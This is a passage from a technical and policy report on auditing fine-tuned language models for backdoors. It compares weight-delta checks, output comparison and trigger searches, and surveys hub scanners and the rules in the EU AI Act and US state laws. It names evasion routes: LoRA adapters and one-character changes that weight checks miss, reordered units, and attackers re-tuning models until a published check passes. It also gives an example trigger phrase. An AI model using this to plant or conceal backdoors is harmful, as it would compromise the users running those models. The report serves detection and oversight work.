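Flags are good enough to decide which models to test first, even when only one in 27 flagged models is bad. Testing the 2,283 flagged models would find 85 bad ones, compared with about two if the same number were chosen at random. A flag can also justify asking the uploader which base model they used, what data they trained on and what the fine-tune is for, since an honest uploader loses little by answering.

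Removing flagged models is much harder to defend. A hub that took down every flagged model would remove 26 clean ones for each bad one. A penalty would need even stronger evidence because it implies wrongdoing, and an honest developer who trained on poisoned data could produce the same weights as an attacker.

Certification would rely on the absence of a flag, which is weak evidence of safety. In the example, an unflagged model has a 1 in 6,500 chance of being bad, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the check. This assumes that all the bad models are of a kind the check usually catches. Bulut's reviewer flagged none of the 12 fine-tunes that changed one character of a host name and none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. If half of the bad uploads were like these, the chance would be 1 in 1,700. If all of them were, an unflagged model would be about as likely to be bad as an unchecked one.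 Attackers can also run a published check on their own models and keep changing them until they pass.

### What a hub scans for today, and what it would need

Hugging Face already scans uploads, but for malicious code. It runs a malware scanner on every file each time someone uploads a change (Hugging Face, *Malware Scanning*). Pickle, a common file format for weights, can run code on the computer that loads it, so the hub lists the code libraries each pickle file calls on to help users spot suspicious ones (Hugging Face, *Pickle Scanning*). The hub also displays results from two security companies. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds inside a model file (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog), and Protect AI's looks for ways to exploit pickle and other formats. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes an analysis of the stored code and the paths it could take when it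 runs.

None of this documentation describes checking the weights for harmful behaviour. A code scanner would find nothing in a backdoored adapter saved in a format that holds only numbers. The word "backdoor" can be misleading. Jiang (2025), which announces the security company Socket's scanner for Hugging Face models, includes backdoors among the scanner's targets, but the danger it describes is that a model file can execute code.

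False alarms are a problem even for code scanners. JFrog advertises that its scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives from other scanners on the platform. An analyst can check a flagged file by reading the code, but may have only a score to go on when a delta is flagged.

To add a weight check, a hub would first need the right base model for each upload. It could start with the 20 model families that account for about half of the models with a recorded origin. Once it has the base model, the hub can handle merged adapters.

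Compressed files are harder to audit because compression rounds the weights, and the rounding error can be larger than the change from fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.43 to 0.44, and the compressed file stores it as 0.4. Subtracting the base then gives a change of −0.03 instead of +0.01. The hub could ask for the uncompressed weights, or skip the delta and compare the compressed model's outputs with the base model's. If it used compressed deltas, it would have to measure the error rates again.

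### A service that runs the training

A service that trains models on customers' data can train its clean comparison models with exactly the same settings, but a hub would usually have to guess the settings an uploader used. Bulut did not test what happens when the training settings differ.

If a weight reading shows that fine-tuning raised "invalid", the service can also search the training file for that word and see which prompts go with it. This could find poison that a spot check would miss. In one of Lelle's experiments on a model with 7 billion weights, 58% of triggered attacks succeeded after fine-tuning on 546 ordinary examples and five poisoned ones. Someone who read 50 random examples from that file would miss all five about 62% of the time. But the search depends on the delta revealing a useful word, and Lelle's weight statistic could not reliably detect backdoors in that model.

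### A customer with a brief

False alarms are a much smaller burden for a customer than for a hub. At a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, a customer that receives one clean update a month would get a false alarm about once every four years. The customer can investigate each alarm and delay the update until the supplier explains the change. A hub could not justify such a strong response, but the customer is only deciding what to run on its own systems.

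Besides writing the brief, the customer can make the audit easier by requiring in the contract that the supplier name the exact base model, keep the weights in their original order and deliver adapters unmerged. A supplier that reorders the hidden units would then be breaking the contract, whatever the reason.

### A regulator whose findings can be challenged

A regulator may have to defend a finding against a supplier that disputes it, so it would need an error rate measured on fine-tunes like the one under review, with the threshold fixed in advance. That rate should be published along with how often the method gives no answer. Bulut cites a study in which two language models audited 103 unedited public models and could both read the weights and run the models. One auditor flagged one model and gave no verdict on the other 102, so reporting only a false positive rate of about 1% would omit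 the fact that it cleared none of them.

The supplier also needs something specific to contest. Bulut's weight page works fairly well for this because the supplier can rerun the fixed script that produced it. If a row shows "invalid" rising where the model would write "test", the supplier can offer an innocent explanation or show that the row is wrong. A classifier's score is just as easy to reproduce, but it doesn't identify any behaviour to explain. A LoRAcle's description does identify a behaviour, but the supplier can't easily check how the LoRAcle derived it from the delta.

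A regulator that uses a language model to interpret the page also risks the model's owner changing or withdrawing it. The regulator could keep the model's exact replies, or instead use Bulut's scripted rule, which is easier to inspect but raised more false alarms.

### What the law asks of people who modify models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

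Few fine-tunes come close to the threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of training data, so if a base model was trained on 3 trillion tokens, a full fine-tune would need about 1 trillion to reach it. At 500 tokens each, the 6,000 insecure coding tasks that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned would total 3 million tokens, about 1/330,000 of that amount. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls outside the rules. However, the guidelines are not binding, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that whether a change is significant is still decided case by case. A small but dangerous fine-tune could, in principle, still count as significant.

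Someone who crosses the threshold must document the modification and its new training data, and have a copyright policy for that data. If the base model is in the Act's systemic-risk class, which covers the most advanced models, the modifier must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Open-source models outside that class are exempt from the technical documentation requirement. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an online service, the service could be responsible, because the European Commission considers control of the weights a possible factor in deciding who made the modification.

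Three US states have passed laws on the most advanced models. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Rules | Who has duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Modifiers who use more than a third of the original training compute | Document the change and the new data |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Publish transparency reports; report serious incidents within 15 days |
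| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Publish transparency reports; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Similar reports; for the largest developers, a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The state laws appear to leave out nearly all third-party fine-tunes. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* covers a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train a model. The total includes any fine-tuning the developer applies to an earlier model, so a large developer's own fine-tunes can count. A third party who fine-tunes a downloaded model with a few GPUs falls far below the threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes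 the Illinois law as closely following the other two. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's original version also covered models trained to imitate a frontier model, but an amendment removed them.

None of these rules requires anyone to inspect a weight delta. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest. The version from before the governor signed it gives auditors access to the materials they reasonably need, but their task is to check whether the developer followed the law and its own published safety framework. If a developer promised in that framework to compare the weights of every fine-tune with the base model's, the auditor would have to check that it did.

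Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An evaluation could include comparing weights. The EU's AI Office took a more modest first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

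Some harmful fine-tunes may break other rules, regardless of how much training they involved. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a ban, effective in December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies to what a system generates, so a suspicious delta could prompt an investigation but would not prove a violation.

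### A staged procedure

An auditor with both sets of weights could start with the delta and use it to guide the tests that run the model:

1. **Find the base and check the layout.** The auditor identifies the base model and measures the size of each matrix's delta, which may expose reordered units.
2. **Read the delta.** The auditor ranks models by suspicion and notes any words that fine-tuning seems to have raised. Besides the 85% that Bulut's reviewer caught, this can reveal backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary text.
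3. **Compare outputs.** The auditor runs the base and the fine-tune on the same text. This caught 46 of Bulut's 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and most of the adapters that the weight page missed. The auditor can also try suspected trigger phrases. Lelle found that thresholds set for this test on a Qwen model also worked on a Llama model.
4. **Compare internal states and search for the trigger.** The activation difference lens can show the subject of a narrow fine-tune, and the strongest input directions of the delta can suggest triggers. The auditor then tests each candidate.
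5. **Compare any confirmed behaviour with the brief.** If there is no brief, the auditor asks the supplier or uploader what the change is for.

Candidate phrases in steps 3 and 4 should vary each part of a suspected trigger. With Lelle's trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", the Qwen models mostly responded to "RFC", but a Llama model learned to respond to almost any phrase that began with "per". A list of only other RFC citations would have suggested the wrong trigger.

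The order of the steps affects how many bad models the auditor finds. The next table applies Bulut's results for full fine-tunes to the 100,000 uploads. His output comparison wrongly flagged one of 160 clean models, and both checks caught 39 of the 47 backdoored ones. The last row assumes that the two checks' false alarms are independent.

| Procedure | Bad models flagged, out of 100 | Clean models flagged | Uploads the hub must run |
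|---|---|---|---|
| Weight check only | 85 | 2,198 | 0 |
| Output comparison on every upload | 98 | 624 | 100,000 |
| Weight check, then output comparison on flagged models | 83 | 14 | 2,283 |

With both steps, about six flags in seven are correct, instead of one in 27. That estimate is probably optimistic. One false alarm in 160 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of almost 3%. At that rate, about 65 clean models would still be flagged, and just over half of the flags would be correct. A clean fine-tune with unusual training data might also set off both checks.

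Checking the weights first avoids running 98% of the uploads, but it misses 15 bad models that the output comparison would have caught. With adapters like Bulut's, it would miss every bad model, because his weight check flagged none of them. A hub should therefore send any upload that its weight check can't read straight to the output comparison. Testing unflagged models at random would help very little, since a sample of 2,000 would contain an average of 0.3 bad ones. If the hub has the resources to run the output comparison on every upload, it should do that and use the weights as a second source of evidence, mainly for backdoors that don't affect a model's outputs on ordinary text.

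A hosting service can justify removing a model once the auditor can reproduce the harmful behaviour. If a certain phrase makes a coding model send requests to an unknown server, the service can show the uploader the prompt and the output, and anyone with the model can repeat the test. A penalty would still require evidence of who introduced the behaviour and whether they meant to.
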